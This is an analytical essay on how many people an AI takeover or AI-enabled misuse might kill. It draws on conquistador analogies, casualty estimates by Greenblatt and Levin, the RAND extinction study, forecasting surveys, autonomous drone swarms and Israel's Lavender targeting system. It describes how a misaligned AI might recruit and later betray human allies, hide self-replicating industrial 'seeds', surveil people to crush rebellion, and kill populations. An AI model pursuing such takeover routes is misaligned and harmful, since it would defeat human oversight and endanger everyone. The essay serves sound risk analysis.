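Robots have weakened the AI Impacts argument only a little so far. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. Most of these robots do one kind of job in a place people have prepared for them.

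General-purpose humanoid robots would matter more, and their production is growing fast, though the exact rate seems to be unknown. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a figure of just over 22,000 for the same period.

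These robots are still poor substitutes for people. In May 2026, a reporter from the Chinese newspaper Qianjiang Evening News (钱江晚报) watched a prototype for garment factories take ten seconds to lift a piece of fabric onto a table. The robot's maker admitted that it could do only simple loading and unloading, at 20% to 30% of a human's efficiency. Humanoid robots also work in BMW, Hyundai and Tesla plants, but Loupia (2026) reports in the French technology site Clubic that several economists and robotics researchers doubt the promised gains.

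Suppose factories make 80,000 humanoids in 2026, production doubles every year, and none of the robots wears out. The total would pass 50 million in 2035. If each robot did only a quarter of a person's work, they wouldn't replace 50 million people until 2037. Lee would object that robots do wear out, and that one whose elbow motor fails after a week is of little use, however many are built. Cotra thinks the robots' software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies, so she expects better AI to make the same hardware much more useful.

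Workers could lose their bargaining power long before robots replaced them. Cotra and Lee both expect a stage when unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces could do physical work with an AI talking them through it. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably. The AI would still need human hands but could easily replace anyone who refused to work. Cotra thinks the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal because, once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough.

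### What happened to the conquistadors' allies

Three conquests from the early sixteenth century show how a small force can use local allies to take over a large region. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, compared them in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. By Kokotajlo's account, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of his allies resented Aztec rule, while other city-states remained loyal, tried to stay neutral or changed sides.

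Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war. He took the emperor hostage, eventually murdered him, and captured the capital in alliance with some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers and fought opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he had. By 1513, with crucial help from local allies, he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

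In Mexico, the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well as their enemies. In Peru, they ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, while they put down revolts. He escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. Kokotajlo describes no similar betrayal by Afonso, who wanted ports rather than empires. Shulman draws on the Aztec case to argue that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could do much of the work of subjugating humanity for an AI.

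Some betrayed allies survived. Tlaxcala, the city-state that sheltered Cortés and became his most important ally, kept its own council and some privileges throughout Spanish rule. But the Spaniards always needed people to farm, mine and pay tribute. Patel makes the general point that much of a conquered region's value lies in its population. An AI that could run its own mines and farms would have no such reason to keep its former allies alive.

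Disease also complicates the comparison. Some critics think smallpox did more than Spanish technology or cunning to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso won without the help of a plague, and that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the capital. It then struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. This reasonably defends his claim about how small forces win, but it makes the allies' position look worse. They chose the winning side, and epidemics that no treaty could stop still killed a great many of them. Waste heat from an AI's factories could likewise kill people who had helped build the factories.

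Kokotajlo acknowledges that he isn't a historian and that a few cases can't prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion. The cases do show that people will help a dangerous newcomer against a ruler they already hate. They are less useful for predicting what happens afterwards, partly because the Spaniards couldn't watch everyone. Manco Inca was able to get out of the city, but Shulman thinks an AI in control of a territory could use the cameras and microphones in people's phones to detect any rebellion immediately.

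### After the usefulness ends

People could suddenly stop being useful to an AI. Shulman describes compact "seeds" of industry, remote facilities with enough equipment to make more equipment and eventually rebuild a whole economy. Building one would require either much better technology than exists today or a very large site. But once an AI had a few of them, it could do without the rest of the world's factories and the people who ran them. Its human allies might not know the seeds existed.

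An AI might still keep its promises to its allies. Shulman notes that treating them well afterwards would take few of its resources, and even slight concern for them might be enough to make it do so. But nobody could check this beforehand. A country that had received working technology from the AI still wouldn't know what the AI would do once it had nothing left to gain from the relationship. Levin expects people to fight back, which he thinks makes either very few deaths or extinction more likely than anything in between.

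An AI would have much more reason to kill people if it stopped needing them before it was safe from them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could firmly control the world while still relying on humans for important physical work. When robots later replaced those workers, killing them wouldn't make the AI any safer, so it might spare them if it cared about them even slightly. If robots instead replaced the workers while human armies could still hurt the AI, people would be dangerous to it and no longer useful. It might then have reason to kill its human allies first, because it had given them the best weapons.

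## Some people or everyone: how deaths would be distributed

The average share of people a forecaster expects an AI takeover to kill doesn't determine how likely she thinks a partial catastrophe is. If her average is 50%, she could be certain that exactly half of humanity would die, or she could think there is an even chance that everyone or no one would die, which would rule out a partial catastrophe.

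Many forecasts lie between these two. Someone who puts 30% on extinction, 30% on no deaths and 40% on the death of half of humanity also arrives at 50%. To judge how likely a partial catastrophe is, you need the probabilities of different death tolls, which people who write about AI takeover seldom give. Ryan Greenblatt and John Clark Levin have each published enough numbers to work out part of the answer.

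### How Greenblatt gets to 50%

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, literal extinction would be about 25% likely and, on average, about half of the people now alive would die. Both estimates combine three causes of death.

Industrial expansion contributes most. Greenblatt keeps his 85% chance that an AI would have at least slight concern for people, but lowers the chance that this wouldn't be enough from 20% to 15%, because some AIs would care much more than slightly. That gives a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) that concern protects people and a 28% chance that it doesn't. Some AIs might not want to expand fast, so he lowers the 28% to a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.

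He estimates that expansion kills about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that. Another 7 come from cases where most people die but not everyone. These cases make up 10% of takeovers, so they must kill about 70% of people on average. The last 7 points come from the milder 75% of takeovers, in which expansion kills an average of about one person in eleven, or more than 700 million people.

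An AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are prominent in an AI's training, so it could end up with odd preferences about us. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably want something less specific than a particular fate for the people alive today. He gives this cause an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. He expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, and to add a 5% chance of extinction.

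The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he says, about 35% of people die. He doesn't show the arithmetic for that number, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. If humanity doesn't go extinct, expansion kills about 16% of people on average, the takeover about 21%, and an AI's active wish to kill perhaps 2 or 3%. If these causes act independently, the share of people who survive all three is

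0.84 × 0.79 × 0.975 ≈ 0.65

so about 35% die. The overall average is then 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

A toll of 35% would be about 2.9 billion people, but this too is an average. It could mean that roughly a third of humanity dies in every takeover that people survive, or that nearly everyone dies in a third of those takeovers and hardly anyone in the rest. Greenblatt presumably expects a mixture, since he says the takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. His figures for expansion imply roughly a 10% chance of a disaster in which most people die and a substantial minority live.

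Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the numbers are guesses multiplied by other guesses. They are still useful for seeing which guesses matter most. If we change only the chance that an AI cares about people even a little, using the 10–15% of the reader who thought it was that low, the estimated chance that expansion kills a high fraction of humanity rises from about a quarter to well over 80%.

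### Levin's reply

Levin expects either very few deaths or nearly total death. He divides the future like this:

| What a superintelligence does | Levin's probability |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone, or all but a tiny fraction whom it keeps in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Kills more than 1% of people but less than 99% | 8% |
| Kills less than 1% of people | 63% |

It would be a mistake to set these figures directly beside Greenblatt's, which apply only after a takeover. Levin's 63% includes futures in which AI never takes over at all. He adds that, conditional on takeover, about 89% of people die on average. He doesn't derive this figure either, but it follows if "takeover" covers every case in which more than 1% of people die, and if the cases between 1% and 99% average half of humanity:

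(29 × 100% + 8 × 50%) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

By the same reasoning, the chance that a takeover kills between 1% and 99% of people is 8 ÷ 37, or about 22%. Even Levin, who thinks partial killing is a narrow target, seems to expect it in more than one takeover out of five. This chance and the average death toll would both be lower if some takeovers killed hardly anyone, like the one Carl Shulman describes in which automated armies stop taking orders. If 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, the average toll would drop to 70% and the chance of partial killing to 17%.

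Part of Levin's disagreement with Greenblatt is about how to classify outcomes. If an AI killed everyone except ten thousand people in a shelter, Levin would group this with extinction, while Greenblatt would count it among the 75% of takeovers that humanity survives. But this can't explain the whole gap. An average of 35% of people die in the takeovers that humanity survives, so at most about 35% of those takeovers can kill nearly everyone. If Greenblatt counted all of those as extinction, his extinction figure would rise from 25% to about 51%, compared with Levin's 78%.

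### Is partial killing a narrow target?

Levin thinks people would fight back if an AI's factories began to boil the oceans. They would either beat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or be exterminated as a threat. For billions to die from the heat while others lived on, he argues, the AI would have to disempower humanity almost instantly and value human survival by just the right amount. It would have to care enough to disarm people without killing them, which would probably take more effort, but not enough to keep its waste heat from killing billions.

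Wars often end in surrender. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that could disarm the world by killing one person in ten thousand would have little need to kill everyone else. But people surrender because they expect to live, and nobody would expect to live through boiling oceans. Levin's argument therefore works well against a long, quiet period of lethal industry but less well against a takeover by threats.

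People might also win a war against an AI only after many had died. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population before the aggressors lost. A similar outcome would fall within Levin's 8%, and he doesn't explain why people would have to win early or not at all.

Levin also argues that defences tend to work until they suddenly fail. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low, but if they stop working, deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres can follow if it loses. He expects that armies, power grids and supply chains will likewise either hold, letting people defeat a hostile superintelligence early, or break, letting it kill everyone.

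Levin's examples don't quite support his claim. If a disease that would have killed 1% of people kills 10% because the hospitals collapse, that is terrible but well short of extinction. The Nazis tried to kill every Jew in Europe and killed about two-thirds of them. In Rwanda in 1994, by common estimates, the killers murdered around three-quarters of the Tutsi. In both cases, many of the survivors lived because somebody else defeated the killers. If an AI had beaten every army on Earth, nobody would be left to defeat it, so Levin is probably right about a worldwide collapse. His argument is weaker if the power fails on one continent and stays on in another.

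Levin compares AI catastrophes to air crashes. In most airliner accidents nobody dies. Among those with at least one death, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%. Only a small range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers, and Levin thinks only a small range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

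Whether an AI catastrophe kills some people or everyone depends a lot on how closely people's fates are linked. Suppose humanity is travelling on 200 planes of equal size, each with an even chance of losing everyone aboard or no one. If the planes crash independently, the share of people who die will usually be between 43% and 57%. If the planes all crash or all survive together, either everyone dies or no one does. An AI that overheats the planet would be like putting everyone on one plane. A war between AIs, a run of failed takeovers or a set of deals with particular governments would be more like having many planes.

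Levin adds that technology can overshoot quickly. For thousands of years nobody could promptly destroy a city centre, but a few decades after Hiroshima people could do it tens of thousands of times over. A superintelligence that kept advancing might likewise soon be able to kill humanity many times over, so it would be in the middle range of power only briefly. An attack at a random moment would probably fall outside that period. But an AI that fears rivals has a reason to attack early, while its power is still limited, as in the Sable and U3 stories.

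Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be rational. When current AIs defy people, he says, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. A future system might run a physics experiment, find that the result overturned its understanding of the world, and set out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Such an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because it is only a billionth of what the AI could have. This is a reasonable objection to estimates that assume the AI weighs its options carefully. But an AI that takes wild risks is also more likely to fail halfway, before it can do without people or after they have noticed. Irrationality should therefore make both extinction and partial catastrophe more likely, and outcomes in which nobody dies less likely.

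### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. He describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they ignored any disaster that would leave survivors. Their report came out in 2025.

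The team looked at three routes to extinction and found that nuclear war would not cause it. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach everyone. Burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Many people would die, but some would survive and could rebuild the population.

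Disease looked more dangerous, and the team judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The main difficulty for the AI is that many communities would cut themselves off, so it would have to reach them or kill them some other way.

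The third route was climate change. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Far stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable, but an AI would have to get factories to produce them on a huge scale without international monitors stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any route:

- the objective of causing extinction;
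- control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support, since it would have to hunt the survivors after society collapsed.

None of the RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, though Vermeer thinks somebody might build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation.

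This study doesn't show that most of humanity would live, though people sometimes take it as reassurance that they would. The death of 99.99% of people is omnicide, and the survival of 800,000 others would be little help to those who died. The study does show that an AI could easily try to kill everyone and fall short. How far short it fell would then matter a great deal, but the team didn't estimate that.

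The Existential Risk Observatory has two main objections. First, the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. Three people trying to guess the plans of something far cleverer than themselves may well miss the method it would use. Second, conquerors usually win without killing everyone, and the Observatory gives Rotterdam as an example of this. An AI would need to kill only enough people to take control. After that it could kill everyone else by any means and at any pace, and it might have billions of years to do it.

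One reader replied that controlling people doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing all of them. The Observatory answered that a ruler has other methods, such as ordering part of the population to kill the rest. The Observatory is right that being spread out protects people less as time passes. A village in the Andes may be too remote for an AI to bother with during a war, but its remoteness wouldn't protect it for ten thousand years.

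But unlimited time doesn't give an AI a reason to kill everyone. Once an AI controls the world, people are no threat to it, and keeping them alive would take a tiny share of its resources. Everyone would die if it still wanted them dead, but they could live for as long as it kept control if it cared about them slightly. The RAND team deliberately left motive out of its study, and the Observatory's reply makes motive the main question.

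### Separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction

The best-known separate forecasts of mass death and extinction come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts took part. The table gives the medians for the superforecasters and for the roughly 30 AI experts. The last column divides the extinction median by the catastrophe median, which gives only a rough idea of how often each group thought a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

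| Group and date | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
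| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The two groups differ enormously about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but much less about whether one by 2100 would kill everyone. Both seem to think that someone would usually survive. They also expect later catastrophes to be more likely to kill everyone, presumably because later AIs would be more capable. The superforecasters put the chance that a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would kill everyone at only about 2%, much lower than their figure for an AI catastrophe.

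Many forecasters doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another compared isolated tribes to raccoons, saying an AI would have no reason to exterminate either because they pose little or no threat to it. Others expected the armed forces of several countries to fight back. Forecasters on the other side said an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill everyone by changing the whole planet, such as by cooling the planet for its computers or removing oxygen to stop metal from rusting. Removing oxygen would kill isolated tribes even if the AI had no reason to target them.

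Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although the tournament paid people to share their best arguments. The organisers also asked forecasters to predict one another's answers. The superforecasters who did best at this put extinction by 2100 at about 5% of catastrophes, and the best AI experts put it at 8%. But there were only five of those experts, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting events decades away.

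The share of AI catastrophes that count as near extinction depends heavily on the definition. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post about forecasts on the website Metaculus, uses a looser one, in which at least 10% of people die within five years and at least 95% within 25. In September 2023, it put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% and the chance of near extinction from AI at 3.39%. Near extinctions therefore made up more than half of the forecast risk of AI catastrophe, compared with about 2% for nuclear war. But this definition allows up to 5% of humanity to survive, or about 410 million people, which is more than the population of the United States. The tournament's definition of extinction allows only about as many survivors as live in a small town.

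Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) asks whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. This is close to the ideal question for studying partial catastrophes, but the forecasts have varied widely. The median for this question, written by the user Tamay, was 68% in about October 2024. With 15 more forecasters it was 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. By August 2025, Metaculus listed it at 22%. Forecasters may also have a reason to predict survival, since, as one commenter joked, nobody will be around to check if they are wrong. A forecast that can fall by two-thirds in under a year isn't much of a guide, and the question doesn't resolve until 2101.

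Newer forecasts mostly cover catastrophe alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures rise to 5% and 10%. Some forecasters doubted that deaths would ever reach a tenth of humanity, expecting smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections first.

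The same panel thought much smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Many such disasters would be too small to count as partial catastrophes. But the panel's two questions don't distinguish between disasters in the huge range from fifty deaths to 800 million deaths, and a lot of uneven harm could fall within it.

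AI systems now make these forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combines the answers of four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In September 2026, their combined forecast was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with the human experts' overall figures of 2% and 5%. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark that July, but nobody can yet score human or AI forecasts for 2100.

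### Surveys that combine death with disempowerment

The most widely quoted numbers on AI risk don't measure how many people would die. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

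A researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance that everyone dies, or a 5% chance that everyone lives comfortably under machines that no one can overrule. The question counts both outcomes. It doesn't count one in which AI kills three billion people but the rest recover and regain control, so a researcher who expected that should have left it out of her answer.

The wording of the question is also a problem. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. The narrower question should not have produced a higher median, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes. No researcher saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers.

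The answers depend at least as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

The headline results of other surveys don't make clear how large a "catastrophic" outcome is. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes before 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%. The two groups probably had different sizes of disaster in mind. The estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all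 humans"* (2026) is clear about the number of deaths, but it leaves out catastrophes that some people survive.

Surveys could fix most of this by adding one question. After estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, respondents could divide it among death tolls of, say, under 1%, 1% to 10%, 10% to 50%, 50% to 99%, and over 99%. Disempowerment would need a separate question, which the institute's AI forecasting project already includes.

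### Capability, motive and time

In 2023, Forecasting Research Institute staff brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks the median worried participant put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

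Much of this gap was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They gave fairly similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. That category included large falls in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, so the two groups could still disagree about how many people would die.

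The groups also disagreed about whether killing every living human would stay difficult for an advanced AI, as do the RAND team and the Existential Risk Observatory. New evidence is most likely to help with this part of the debate, since researchers can test what AI systems can do. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments would. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that one of the best test questions they found for 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

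An AI's motives are harder to test. The two groups disagreed about how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and Greenblatt and his critics disagree about how often AIs would care slightly about people. Levin also disagrees with Greenblatt partly about motive, because he doubts that a rogue AI would base its actions on any stable weighing of downsides. But his air-crash comparison is mostly about capability and timing. It concerns how long an AI would be able to kill billions of people but not everyone, and whether it would strike during that period.

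Forecasters who agree on all of this can still give different answers if they stop counting at different dates. If an AI took over in 2090 and caused humanity to die out slowly by 2250, that would count as extinction under Greenblatt's 300-year rule but not in the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

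## Harm aimed at chosen groups by people using AI

People who use AI to kill usually want someone to survive, starting with themselves. Misuse therefore tends to harm some people and spare others, whereas a misaligned AI might have no reason to spare anyone. A dictator who massacres a rebellious province still wants to keep the capital and the army. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a company that releases a disease vaccinates its own staff first.

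Not every attacker targets a particular group. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to spare only its own members, and a few people might want to spare no one. Someone who wants to kill only one group may also pick a weapon that kills indiscriminately, such as a contagious disease. Bombs and germs are crude tools for choosing victims, but AI could make it much easier to choose them one at a time.

### Weapons that pick out people

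Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2015 that small autonomous weapons would be a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. His argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, starts from the fact that nobody has to supervise each weapon after launch.

Jones (2021), in *10 Reasons Why Autonomous Weapons Must be Stopped*, points out that to do twice as much harm with guns, an army needs twice as many soldiers to fire them. But one person could launch as many autonomous weapons as they could afford.

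Attackers might be able to afford many autonomous weapons. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a transcript from the House of Lords, he guesses that each might cost as little as a landmine, or about £6. He thinks a weapon that worked 80% of the time would be good enough for an army, because it could send three. If the three failed independently, at least one would work 99.2% of the time.

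Russell thinks a swarm of weapons with cameras could select its victims, such as all the males aged 12 to 60 in a city or all the members of an ethnic or religious group, whereas a nuclear bomb kills whoever is nearby. Jones adds that sensors might also be used to identify people by religious dress. The attack would leave the buildings standing and produce no radiation, so an attacker who wanted the land without its inhabitants could move in immediately.

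Russell also worries that a swarm attack could grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, with no obvious moment for other governments to step in. The first use of a nuclear weapon in a war, by contrast, would be unmistakable.

He expects the weapons to spread once factories mass-produce them, as rifles have. About 100 million AK-47s are outside government hands. In the 1960s, American scientists similarly warned that biological weapons, as a cheap means of mass killing, would make the United States less safe. Richard Nixon renounced such weapons in 1969.

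Some of the technology is already on sale, including the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. A 2021 UN report said that Kargus had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya the year before, and Russell takes this as autonomous killing. In 2023 Turkey's ambassador in Geneva denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, but Russell had saved the original advertisements, which promised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. The advertisements are weaker evidence of what happened in Libya than of what the maker claimed.

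### Could anyone build enough of them?

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that autonomous weapons will soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. Their main reason is that they think too few of these weapons will be available. They cite a 2019 estimate that buyers worldwide would purchase about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade.

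That estimate is now outdated. Ukraine's government says its factories made more than two million drones in 2024. People steer most of these drones by remote control, but their production shows that a country at war can build small aircraft in huge numbers.

Maas and colleagues also compare costs. They cite a calculation by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumes that each weapon costs $100, half of them fail, and delivering them doubles the bill. An attack that killed 100,000 people would then cost

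100,000 ÷ 0.5 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

or $400 per death. By comparison, one American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. With Russell's £6 weapons, the price would fall to about £24 per death.

On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million, but a partial catastrophe could be much smaller. Killing an ethnic minority of 40,000 people would take 80,000 drones and $16 million, which almost any government could afford. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide inside a country as possible exceptions that need more research. Their doubts about supply are a fairly good reason not to fear a worldwide massacre, but they do little to rule out a local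 one.

Russell accepts that a limited supply of weapons would constrain terrorists. The Islamic State group fitted weapons to civilian drones, but he doubts it could have run a factory that made millions of them, and he thinks human pilots do a better job anyway when there are only a few drones. States, and anyone who can buy from their suppliers, are the bigger danger.

Victims might also defend themselves by fooling recognition software. Russell describes how researchers put barely visible markings on a plastic turtle that made such software classify it as a rifle. An army that obtained an enemy's recognition code could print a pattern on its tanks that made the software classify them as ostriches. It could also mark lampposts so that the software classified them as tanks and the enemy wasted weapons on them.

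These defences would help armies much more than civilians. A persecuted minority is unlikely to have a copy of the government's code, and the government that is hunting it controls the country's air defences. Staying indoors would help, but people eventually have to go out for food, and by 2015 researchers had flown formations of quadcopters through narrow windows.

### Mistakes and precision

Some governments argue that autonomous weapons would protect civilians. At the UN talks, American and British delegates have said that automated target identification could improve speed, precision and accuracy. Russell replies that this argument assumes armies would use the new weapons exactly as they use remotely piloted drones. If more people used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even if each strike were more accurate. He also criticises people who assume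 that only their own side will have the weapons.

The precision argument has a simpler problem when the danger is genocide. A more accurate weapon protects civilians when the attacker is trying to avoid them, but it kills more of them when they are the target.

It is much less clear that sensors could recognise an ethnic group. Jones notes that face recognition makes more mistakes with women and people of colour, and many ethnic groups look just like their neighbours. When the target group is small, even a low error rate leads to many deaths outside it. Suppose 20,000 of a city's million people belong to the group, and the weapons find and kill 18,000 of them, or 90%.

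| Share of outsiders the weapons mistake for members | Outsiders killed | Outsiders as a share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,000 | 73% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 35% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 5% |

A weapon that misidentified one outsider in twenty as a member of the targeted group would mostly kill outsiders. A government with supporters in the city would probably hesitate to use it, though a foreign enemy might not.

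Killers can also identify their victims from personal records instead of faces. In Rwanda in 1994, the militias checked identity cards, which stated each person's ethnicity. A modern state could list people from its registers and phone records, then send weapons to find them. The best-documented case of software selecting people to kill also used data about individuals.

### Lavender

Abraham (April 2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army could assassinate. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its dataset. Those with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names.

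Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why a target was chosen or the raw intelligence behind the choice. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to Abraham, the army did this knowing that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases.

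If the error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake. The true number depends on who counts as a militant. Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, and Fortune reports that its dataset included some civil defence workers. A system that learns from examples like these will apply the same confused definition of a militant to everyone it scores.

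Lavender selected individuals, but the strikes killed other people too. The Conversation describes two related systems from the same reporting. Habsora picked out buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a person on Lavender's list came home, often to his family. Abraham also reports that the army had a permissive policy on casualties.

The army responded that the computer's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It did not deny that Lavender existed, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% come from Abraham's anonymous sources, and Fortune could not verify what they said. But the army and its critics agree that software helped guide the targeting, and mainly disagree about how much thought people put in afterwards.

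Later work has been more critical still. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis of Lavender. The analysis found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

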